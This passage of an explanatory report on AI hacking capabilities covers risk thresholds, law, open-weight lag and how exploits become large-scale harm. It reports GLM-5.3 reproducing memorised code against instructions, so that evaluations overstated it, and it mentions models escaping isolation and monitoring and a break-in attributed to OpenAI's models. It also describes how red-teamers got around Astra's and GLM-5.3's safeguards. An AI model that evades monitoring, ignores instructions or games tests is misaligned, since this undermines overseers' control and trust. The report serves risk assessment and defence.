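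For the public version, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added monitors that can block an answer before the user sees it. Users outside its vetted programme cannot use the model for large-scale automated searches for flaws or for chaining exploits together. In OpenAI's tests, the public version completed only 2.4% of requests for a basic exploit that demonstrates a flaw. OpenAI's automated attackers, which could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, still found new ways to extract help with exploits. OpenAI added countermeasures and continued testing.

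### Could OpenAI release a Critical model?

Many people had understood the Critical level as a ban on release. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* described it as the level "at which models are unsafe to be released publicly". That description is close to the original rule but not to the one in force at the time.

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises it in the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* as limiting release or development according to risk level. OpenAI scored a model's risk before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that score was "high" or lower, which ruled out further work on a model still rated "critical". A model rated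 "critical" before safeguards could in principle be released if they lowered its score to "medium" or below.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels. It now rates the ability itself and decides separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. These rules allow it to release a Critical model, and it released one, Astra, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

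The halt on development is harder to assess. OpenAI paused the Astra work that failed its new controls and let the rest continue. The framework required no more than that if OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI was still designing and installing many of those safeguards in August, after learning that the model might need them.

The company had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In mid-August 2026 it said it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later it judged Astra by the 2025 definition. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new training practices as still in development. The rule did lead to expensive precautions, but OpenAI decided much of what "Critical" required only after it had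 a Critical model.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The first version of Google DeepMind's equivalent document, the Frontier Safety Framework, came out in May 2024 and had two cyber levels. A model reached one if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and the other if it let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. The September 2025 version has a single level, which a model reaches when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. DeepMind now classifies a model by how much harm it would add, whereas OpenAI classifies it by what it can do. Added harm is closer to what the public cares about, but no laboratory test measures it directly, so somebody has to estimate who would use the model and what they would have done without it.

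Anthropic, by contrast, set no formal threshold for hacking in the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, though it did set them for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that accelerates AI research. It listed cyber operations as an ability that needed more study, and said it would consider releasing models with this ability in stages or to selected users. In keeping with that approach, its decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a judgement about one model and did not follow from a cyber threshold.

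The company without a cyber threshold withheld its model. Five months later OpenAI, which had the most alarming label, released a stronger model to the public, partly because it thought its safeguards had improved enough. The terms of a model's release are therefore a better guide than its rating to who can use a dangerous ability.

### The legal definitions

The European Union and California have both put cyberattacks into law or official guidance on advanced AI, with quite different tests.

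The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the code's wording, defining cyber offence as the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical systems. A model might do this by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or significantly increasing the damage they can do. The code gives automated vulnerability discovery and exploit writing as examples, but sets no threshold, in deaths or money, at which the risk becomes systemic.

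California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks and must report serious safety incidents to the state, but the law does not forbid them to release a model that poses such a risk.

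The incident must also be of a listed kind. A cyberattack qualifies under its own heading only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a criminal asks a model for an exploit, checks it and uses it to shut down a city's water supply. The harm might exceed both of California's figures, but a person supervised the attack, so it appears to fall outside that heading. If the criminal had instead told an agent to shut down the water and left it unsupervised, the attack would probably fall under the heading. The EU definition covers both cases. This is a large difference, because much of the dispute over restricting access concerns criminals who use AI as a tool.

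California's figures also differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The catastrophic scenarios OpenAI used to test its safeguards for Astra included an intrusion into international finance with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Such an attack would probably be catastrophic by California's measure but could fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. People who disagree about whether AI hacking is a catastrophic risk may therefore be using the word for events that differ a hundredfold in size.

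### The comparison with biological weapons

OpenAI lists cybersecurity alongside biological and chemical weapons, with the same two levels and the same instruction to halt development at Critical. The case for this starts with scale, because skilled attackers are scarce but anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of a model. In OpenAI's other two scenarios for Astra, an exploit could spread by itself between machines through a widely used system, or an attack could disrupt industrial controls or other critical infrastructure. A self-spreading exploit is the closest thing in computing to an epidemic, and it can spread faster than administrators can install a fix.

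Another reason, which has no parallel in biology, is that a model good at breaking into software may be able to defeat the isolation and monitoring software that developers rely on to control it. OpenAI included this danger in its description of the High level, warning that the company could lose the ability to track all other risks. The Hugging Face incident made the warning much more concrete.

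Critics of the category answer that a flaw, unlike a pathogen, can be patched. Once a maintainer has written the missing length check for the office program, everyone can easily copy the fix, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. OpenAI's criteria for the categories it tracks require the harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Patching counts against the claim that cyber harm is impossible to remedy, but an attack on a hospital or a power grid can still cause immediate harm, and the patch gap leaves many machines exposed for a time. Software can recover better than a population can, which is a reason to expect fewer deaths but not to exclude cyberattacks from the category.

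OpenAI also writes of a new pathogen that could cause millions of deaths when it describes a Critical biological model, but for a Critical cyber model it writes only of "catastrophe" from hacked military or industrial systems. Without a figure for cyber harm, the comparison between the two is weaker on the scale of harm, where it most needs support.

The other main objection is that security engineers look for flaws and write exploits as part of their daily work, whereas few people have a legitimate reason to make a virus more dangerous. A developer can refuse nearly everyone who asks for help with the latter and inconvenience only a few researchers. OpenAI concedes much of this. In December 2025 it wrote that no system could guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". In its cybersecurity action plan, it rejects both unrestricted release and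 limiting such abilities to a few organisations.

Supporters of the classification can reply that it requires a developer to have safeguards but doesn't specify which ones. A company could respond to a High rating in biology with broad refusals, and to the same rating in cybersecurity with identity checks, monitoring and generous access for defenders. This is persuasive as long as the people who choose the safeguards treat the two fields differently. If they use broad refusals in cybersecurity too, a small hospital's only security engineer will be refused help because of rules meant for attackers.

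### Ability and marginal risk

The most serious objection to thresholds is that they measure what a model can do, not its marginal risk, which is the harm its release would add beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose 100 criminal groups already have a model that can write a certain kind of exploit, and a new model of equal ability would reach five more. The new model would get the same rating as the first. Restricting it would hardly reduce attacks, but may keep it from thousands of defenders.

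OpenAI tracks only harms that are "net new", meaning that people could not have caused them at the same scale and cost with the tools available in about 2021 and without advanced AI. A harm from a model can therefore count as net new in 2026 even if several rivals offer the same ability. This criterion doesn't address the objection, which is about adding one more AI model to a world that already has several.

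OpenAI does consider marginal risk later, when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but its own model's rating would stay the same. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. California's law is stricter. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI model that the law regulates. So a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's would give the same answer.

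There are good reasons for this strictness. A developer can test a model's ability before release but can only guess at its marginal risk, which depends on what rivals publish next month and which criminals notice. The developer also has an incentive to guess low. If every company may count its rivals' models as part of the existing risk, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little, even though the releases together make the ability available to everyone. OpenAI says it attached its conditions to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

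These replies justify using a model's capability to decide when a developer must stop and assess the model, but not keeping the same restrictions indefinitely. OpenAI gave its first High rating in February 2026, and by July even its cheapest new model had one. The rating meant the same thing in both months, but in February a refusal denied an attacker a rare capability. How much a refusal achieves later depends on how soon the attacker can get a comparable model elsewhere.

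## How the capability spreads beyond restricted models

An attacker who cannot get Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber may get similar capabilities another way. A rival company may build a comparable model. Someone may copy a restricted model's skill into another model, rent an approved user's account, or steal the weights. A developer may also publish the weights of its own model, making it available to everyone. These routes differ in how soon they become available and whether anyone can close them.

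### Rival developers and better harnesses

Other companies have been very quick to develop the capability independently. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in AISI's tests the same spring. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* described this as a sign that Mythos Preview reflected general progress more than a unique leap. That fits Carlini and colleagues' view that its ability to write exploits is a by-product of better coding and reasoning. Rival companies are pursuing those improvements too. Cheaper models have also improved. In August, Johnson's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers were increasingly worried about mid-priced models, which many more people can afford to run.

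A second company's closed model helps an attacker only if its safeguards are weaker than the first's. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse most requests for exploits from unvetted users, so having both companies doesn't double an attacker's chances.

A better harness can improve a model's results without changing the model, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The company sells cybersecurity services and so has an interest in alarming its customers, but Pesoli and colleagues made much the same point about defence.

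Harnesses are ordinary software, so once one group writes a good one, thousands of others can copy it. An open-weight model that looked harmless in its first month may therefore become dangerous later, when its developer can no longer withdraw it. Open-weight models may still not catch up with closed ones, since the same harness may improve closed models just as much.

### Copying, resale and theft

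Developers can also train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which is called distillation. They send the stronger model a large number of problems, collect its answers, discard the bad ones and train the weaker model to produce answers like the rest. They need accounts but not the stronger model's weights, so they can do this with any model sold to the public. However, the weaker model can learn only from the answers the stronger one gives, so if safeguards block requests for exploits, the training data will contain few of them.

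Someone who buys a resold account gets the real model as soon as it comes out, but also gets its safeguards and monitoring, and loses access once the developer notices. A vetted account is worth much more to a criminal than an ordinary one because the developer has removed most of the refusals. A developer can also cut off the kind of access gained by the group that reached Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

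Nobody can cut off access to a model's weights once they have been stolen or published. An intelligence service that stole the weights would probably keep them secret, so the theft would end the delay in access for that service but not shorten it for ordinary criminals. If the thief published the weights, the delay would end for everyone.

Some users also get forbidden help from a public model by getting around its safeguards, as OpenAI's automated attackers did with Astra.

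### How AISI measures the lag

The open-weight lag is how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed models on the same tests. It puts a rough upper limit on how long restricting a closed model can keep its abilities from other people. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

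AISI tested two models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on 70 short exercises in skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, breaking codes and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the exercises were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

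AISI then looked for closed models with about the same average success rate and counted the months between the release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The matches stayed the same when AISI allowed 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 exercises.

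The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

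Small weaknesses matter more in a long attack because each step depends on the ones before it. If a model cannot recover from a failure, a 98% success rate at each step gives it about a 52% chance of completing all 32 steps (0.98³²). A model with a 95% success rate has only about a 19% chance. A short exercise would hardly distinguish the two models. Real models can retry a failed step, so the true effect is smaller, but a long attack also requires them to retain and use information found many steps earlier.

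UK AISI had fewer simulated networks than exercises, so it regards the longer lag on the networks as weaker evidence. It also could not tell whether the open-weight models stalled because a step was too hard or because they could not sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, a better harness might shorten the lag without a new model.

The open-weight models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On exercises that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per exercise and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

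Someone could therefore solve about 45 such exercises with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens rather than the same budget, so its estimate probably overstates the lag for an attacker with little money. Cheap retries help much less inside a guarded network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result by a different method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several tests into a single score that accounts for how hard each task is. It rates the open-weight model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6, again a lag of four months. But closed models had improved so much in the meantime that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, the model whose release people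 feared.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated criminal purpose. CAISI measured the closed models' abilities with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot do. For a person without vetted access, an open-weight model that will help can therefore be a better tool than a more skilled closed model that may refuse, even while the open-weight model is months behind. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 defensively, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after the safeguards on US models got in the way.

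Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together before that date. The table combines figures from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
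|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited for full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the leading US models. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given network access. It could not do so reliably, but an attacker with many such targets would need only some attempts to succeed.

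### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. During that time only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. The company argued that the release would benefit defenders, saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400. But as Axios noted, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

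The delay resembled Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview but lasted only two weeks. Partners could find and report some serious flaws in that time, but many organisations would not have installed the fixes before the weights came out.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further rather than starting from scratch. It used a larger set of simulated workspaces in which the model attempts a task and is rewarded if it succeeds. Some tasks rewarded finding security flaws. In Z.ai's own tests, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model of June 2026. Z.ai had aimed to make the model better at finding flaws and had not expected exploit-writing to improve so much.

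This took two months. Anyone with enough money and expertise could in principle do the same to someone else's open-weight model. Testing the model on its release day would not reveal what it could do after such training.

Outside evaluators also found a large improvement. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploits. Less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at the company concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never defeated those on Claude models. Anthropic competes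 with Z.ai and sells the safeguarded alternative, so the safeguard comparison needs independent confirmation more than the finding about exploits does.

### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox, a browser that people use every day. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so a security fix can become visible before users receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report giving GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to turn upcoming fixes into an attack.

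GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case it built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, even if the visitor didn't click anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers presented the work to the model as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model stopped them.

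To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine a flaw revealed by a fix with another that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. That should make similar attacks harder in future.

The $1,000 price leaves out most of the project's cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would have to do some of that work or get it from somebody else, but could then reuse it for each new version. The researchers spent a similar amount on Google Chrome without success. They warn against reading much into this failure, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

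Mythos Preview had earlier produced an apparently worse result, building working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. But the two experiments are hard to compare. Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Epoch AI counted versions of the browser, each of which might offer several fixes to choose from. Anthropic also required the exploit to run the attacker's code, whereas Epoch AI required it to read a file. Epoch AI's experiment does show that by October a freely downloadable model could do work for which attackers had previously needed rare expertise or access to a restricted model.

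### Estimates from October to December

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an index that Epoch AI built from cyber tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) describes this as a comparison with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from the newsletter's date, 23 October, gives about April, when Mythos Preview appeared, while counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives the start of the year. The lag between the same two models can therefore differ depending on whether one counts from the announcement, the publication of the weights or the day of the estimate.

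The newest estimate comes from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI compared it with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures than the older ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

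A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be chance, so these results support a rough tie but do not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. Neither model completed the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed. Nobody was defending any of the networks.

| Published in 2026 | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
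| July | GLM-5.2, short exercises | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | UK AISI |
| July | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months | UK AISI |
| July | GLM-5.2, combined tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| October | GLM-5.3, combined tests | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated networks | Mythos 5 | About 4 months to release, 5 to weights | UK AISI |

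*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The reduction may still have worked despite AISI's later result, because breaking into a simulated network may depend more on planning and known weaknesses than on writing new exploits. But the model refused none of AISI's tasks, and anyone who downloads it can try to restore the ability through further training.

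### Months and danger levels

Defenders can use a lag in months to estimate how much warning they will get before a new ability becomes available to everyone, but not to judge how dangerous the available models already are. For that they need to know whether open-weight models have passed some fixed level, such as being able to take over a small, weakly defended company network without help.

Mythos Preview passed that level in April 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, although Kimi K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts. If the lag then stays at five months, defenders will always have five months' warning of the newest abilities, but by July 2027 anyone will have been able to attack small networks this way for a year. Consistent with this, AISI found in December that the lag had "broadly held" since July, while the abilities of the best open-weight model had risen from about those of Opus 4.6 to about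 those of Mythos 5.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. If closed models improve suddenly and open-weight models improve slowly, the lag will grow, but a hospital will be no safer if last year's models can break into its computers. A short lag can also coincide with a large difference in ability if the closed models have just improved sharply, as they had when CAISI tested GLM-5.2.

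A company therefore needs to know how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones before it decides how long to withhold a new model. If it is deciding whether to keep refusing an older kind of request, it needs to know whether open-weight models can already fulfil such requests. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecasts that open-weight models will probably have the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

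### Do the tests understate open-weight models?

Some tests have shown hardly any lag. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the software companies Graphistry and Semgrep found in June that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading US models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. But a few weeks later, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the strongest US models.

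One possible reason is that the government institutes did not draw out the model's full ability. UK AISI accepts that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it did not adjust its set-up to suit them. A fixed token limit can also lower the score of a model that reasons at great length, and a general-purpose harness can do the same to one that loses track in long sessions. An attacker who used the same model every day would learn to work around these habits.

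A better explanation is that the tests measured different skills. GLM-5.3's results show the same split. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and trigger known flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, the two models were more than 20 points apart. CyberGym may have become too easy to separate the leading models, but the pattern agrees with the earlier evidence that finding flaws is easier than exploiting them. The lag seems very short for finding flaws, longer for writing exploits, and longest for attacks with many steps.

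Tests can also overstate what a model can do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation by the security company Irregular, whose researchers inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts they examined, the model had used code memorized from training. A model that has memorized the original office program, with its length check, can detect that the check is missing without understanding why it matters. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when the researchers had forbidden it.

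Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code, so this casts more doubt on how good all these models are than on the estimated lag between open and closed ones. The company also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, which depend less on remembering a program's code. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

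### Does distillation explain the catch-up?

Several Americans have accused Chinese developers of copying US models. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

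The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's results fit this accusation. The model was close to leading Western models on general tests but far behind on exploits. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about hacking, so a developer who copied Claude's answers would collect plenty of good code but few exploits. If this is right, the safeguards keep the most dangerous skill out of copied models as well as stopping individual criminals.

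But the same results would appear if Moonshot had built its model without copying and had just not trained it much on hacking. GLM-5.3 is evidence that such training can matter a great deal, since Z.ai says it more than doubled its model's exploit score in two months using its own practice environments. Z.ai could still have used distillation to make GLM-5.2 a good programmer in the first place. Copying may explain part of the catch-up in general ability, but it's a poor explanation for the sudden improvement in exploits.

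If Chinese developers depend on answers copied from American models, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and closing the accounts that collect them. If the developers mostly need practice environments and computing power, closing those accounts would slow them only a little.

### Two conclusions from the same facts

One view is that restriction is futile. SecureWorld's *Alert* observes that US export controls cannot reach a model that anyone can download. It quotes John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo, who believes the days when governments and large organisations could keep the most dangerous technology to themselves "are past". On this view, withholding an American model only makes defenders use a weaker one or a Chinese one.

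The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has gone further and argued that the restriction was not very important even at the start. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the level of Mythos Preview, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of disaster. In Lambert's view, if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April, there would have been more incidents but no sudden collapse. At the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerabilities, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted to being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

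Others conclude that governments or developers must restrict open release too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Fasano and colleagues likewise judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards had significantly increased what malicious people could do, though defenders could also benefit. If each open release ends the protection that a developer gains by restricting its own model, making that protection last requires action on open releases.

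The lag alone supports neither conclusion. Restriction is futile only if defenders gain nothing from an extra four to seven months, which depends on how many flaws they can fix in that time. Restricting open release works only if the companies that lead it, Z.ai and Moonshot, can be persuaded or forced to comply, and both are in Beijing. They have shown a little restraint so far. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks, and Moonshot weakened its model's ability to write exploits before publishing it.

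## How a software flaw becomes large-scale harm

An exploit harms nobody until someone uses it, and even then the damage is usually limited. Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model and gets it to write an exploit for the office program that stores visitors' names. The exploit takes over one server at a time, and only at organisations that run the program and let outsiders connect to it. To cause large-scale damage, as attackers did twice in 2017 without AI, the criminal would have to reach thousands of servers, get past their other defences, destroy something hard to replace, and do all this faster than the victims could recover.

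### WannaCry and NotPetya

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in the file-sharing service of Windows, kept it secret and wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue. The agency then lost control of the exploit. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, which the US and British governments later attributed to North Korea. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. It was also a worm, and it used EternalBlue to copy itself from one computer to the next without anyone having to click on anything.

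Within days WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Saira Ghafur and colleagues later studied hospital records and found no rise in deaths. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated the worldwide cost at $4 billion, while others estimated hundreds of millions.

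WannaCry could have spread much further. On the first day, a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the program tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and he registered the address to track infections. He learned only afterwards that WannaCry shut down if the address responded, so registering it had stopped most new copies from working. Computers with Microsoft's March update were already immune to the exploit, and many firewalls blocked internet traffic to the file-sharing service it targeted.

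NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the US and British governments, Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by many companies doing business in Ukraine. Inside a company's network, NotPetya spread using EternalBlue and also by collecting passwords from infected computers to log in to others. One computer without the fix could therefore expose hundreds that had it. NotPetya demanded a ransom, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

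After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It had lost nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. Staff found one intact copy in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected an office before the attack. Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug maker Merck about $870 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. NotPetya spread mostly inside company networks and along the connections between them, so an organisation with no link to Ukraine was fairly safe.

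Whether these attacks were catastrophic depends on the definition. NotPetya cost ten times the $1 billion threshold in California's law, but much of that was lost business, which may not count as property damage or loss. OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least ten times NotPetya's cost. Neither attack is known to have killed close to the 50 people that would meet California's other threshold, or the thousands that would meet OpenAI's.

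### Which steps AI makes easier

In 2017, it took an intelligence agency to find the flaw and write the exploit, and the attackers got both from a leak. Attackers now depend far less on leaks, because anyone can download an AI model that writes working exploits for some widely used programs.

But EternalBlue was exceptional. A worm could use it because it attacked a service that ran on most Windows computers and accepted connections from other machines. Most exploits lack one of these properties. The 948 Linux exploits that GPT-6 Cyber built all require an account on the machine, and the Firefox exploits built with GLM-5.3 work only if the victim visits the attacker's web page. Lambert uses the Firefox case to argue that finding an exploit is only one of many steps. A tenfold increase in exploits therefore does not mean a tenfold increase in exploits like EternalBlue.

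AI makes a bigger difference to how many targets an attacker can reach when the attack doesn't use a worm. Previously, an attacker without a flaw common to all the victims needed skilled people to study each organisation separately. An AI agent can examine a company's systems, try whatever weakness it finds and move on to the next company. With enough agents, a criminal group could break into a hundred organisations through a hundred different weaknesses in the same week. This would be slower than WannaCry, but no single patch or lucky discovery would stop it.

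Getting past other defences remains difficult. An intruder who controls one server may still face monitoring software, separate networks and staff who respond to alarms. Models have completed attacks on simulated networks with some of these protections, but nobody was defending those networks. But NotPetya got past a good deal of security with a simple method, using stolen passwords, which an agent can also try.

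Causing lasting damage depends on motive as well as ability. A ransomware group usually wants its victims to recover after they pay, because otherwise future victims will not pay. States that could attack a power grid have to consider retaliation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. Physical damage also requires knowledge of the particular plant. AI therefore leaves most of these obstacles in place. They offer less protection against programs that spread by themselves, which can do damage beyond their intended target. NotPetya was apparently aimed at Ukraine but also crippled a Danish shipping company.

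The last obstacle is recovery. AI can speed up an attack, but it can also help engineers trace and repair the damage. Simultaneous attacks are the main danger, because victims rely on the same small pool of experts. If a hundred companies needed their networks rebuilt in the same week, they couldn't all find help, though they could if the work were spread over a year.

The later steps lower the chance that any particular exploit leads to disaster, but the overall risk can still rise if AI gives attackers many more exploits to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new exploit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through every remaining step. If attackers obtain ten a year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 1%. If they obtain 500, it is about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. In practice, defenders would learn from the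 early ones, so the increase would be smaller.

### The warnings of April and Lambert's reply

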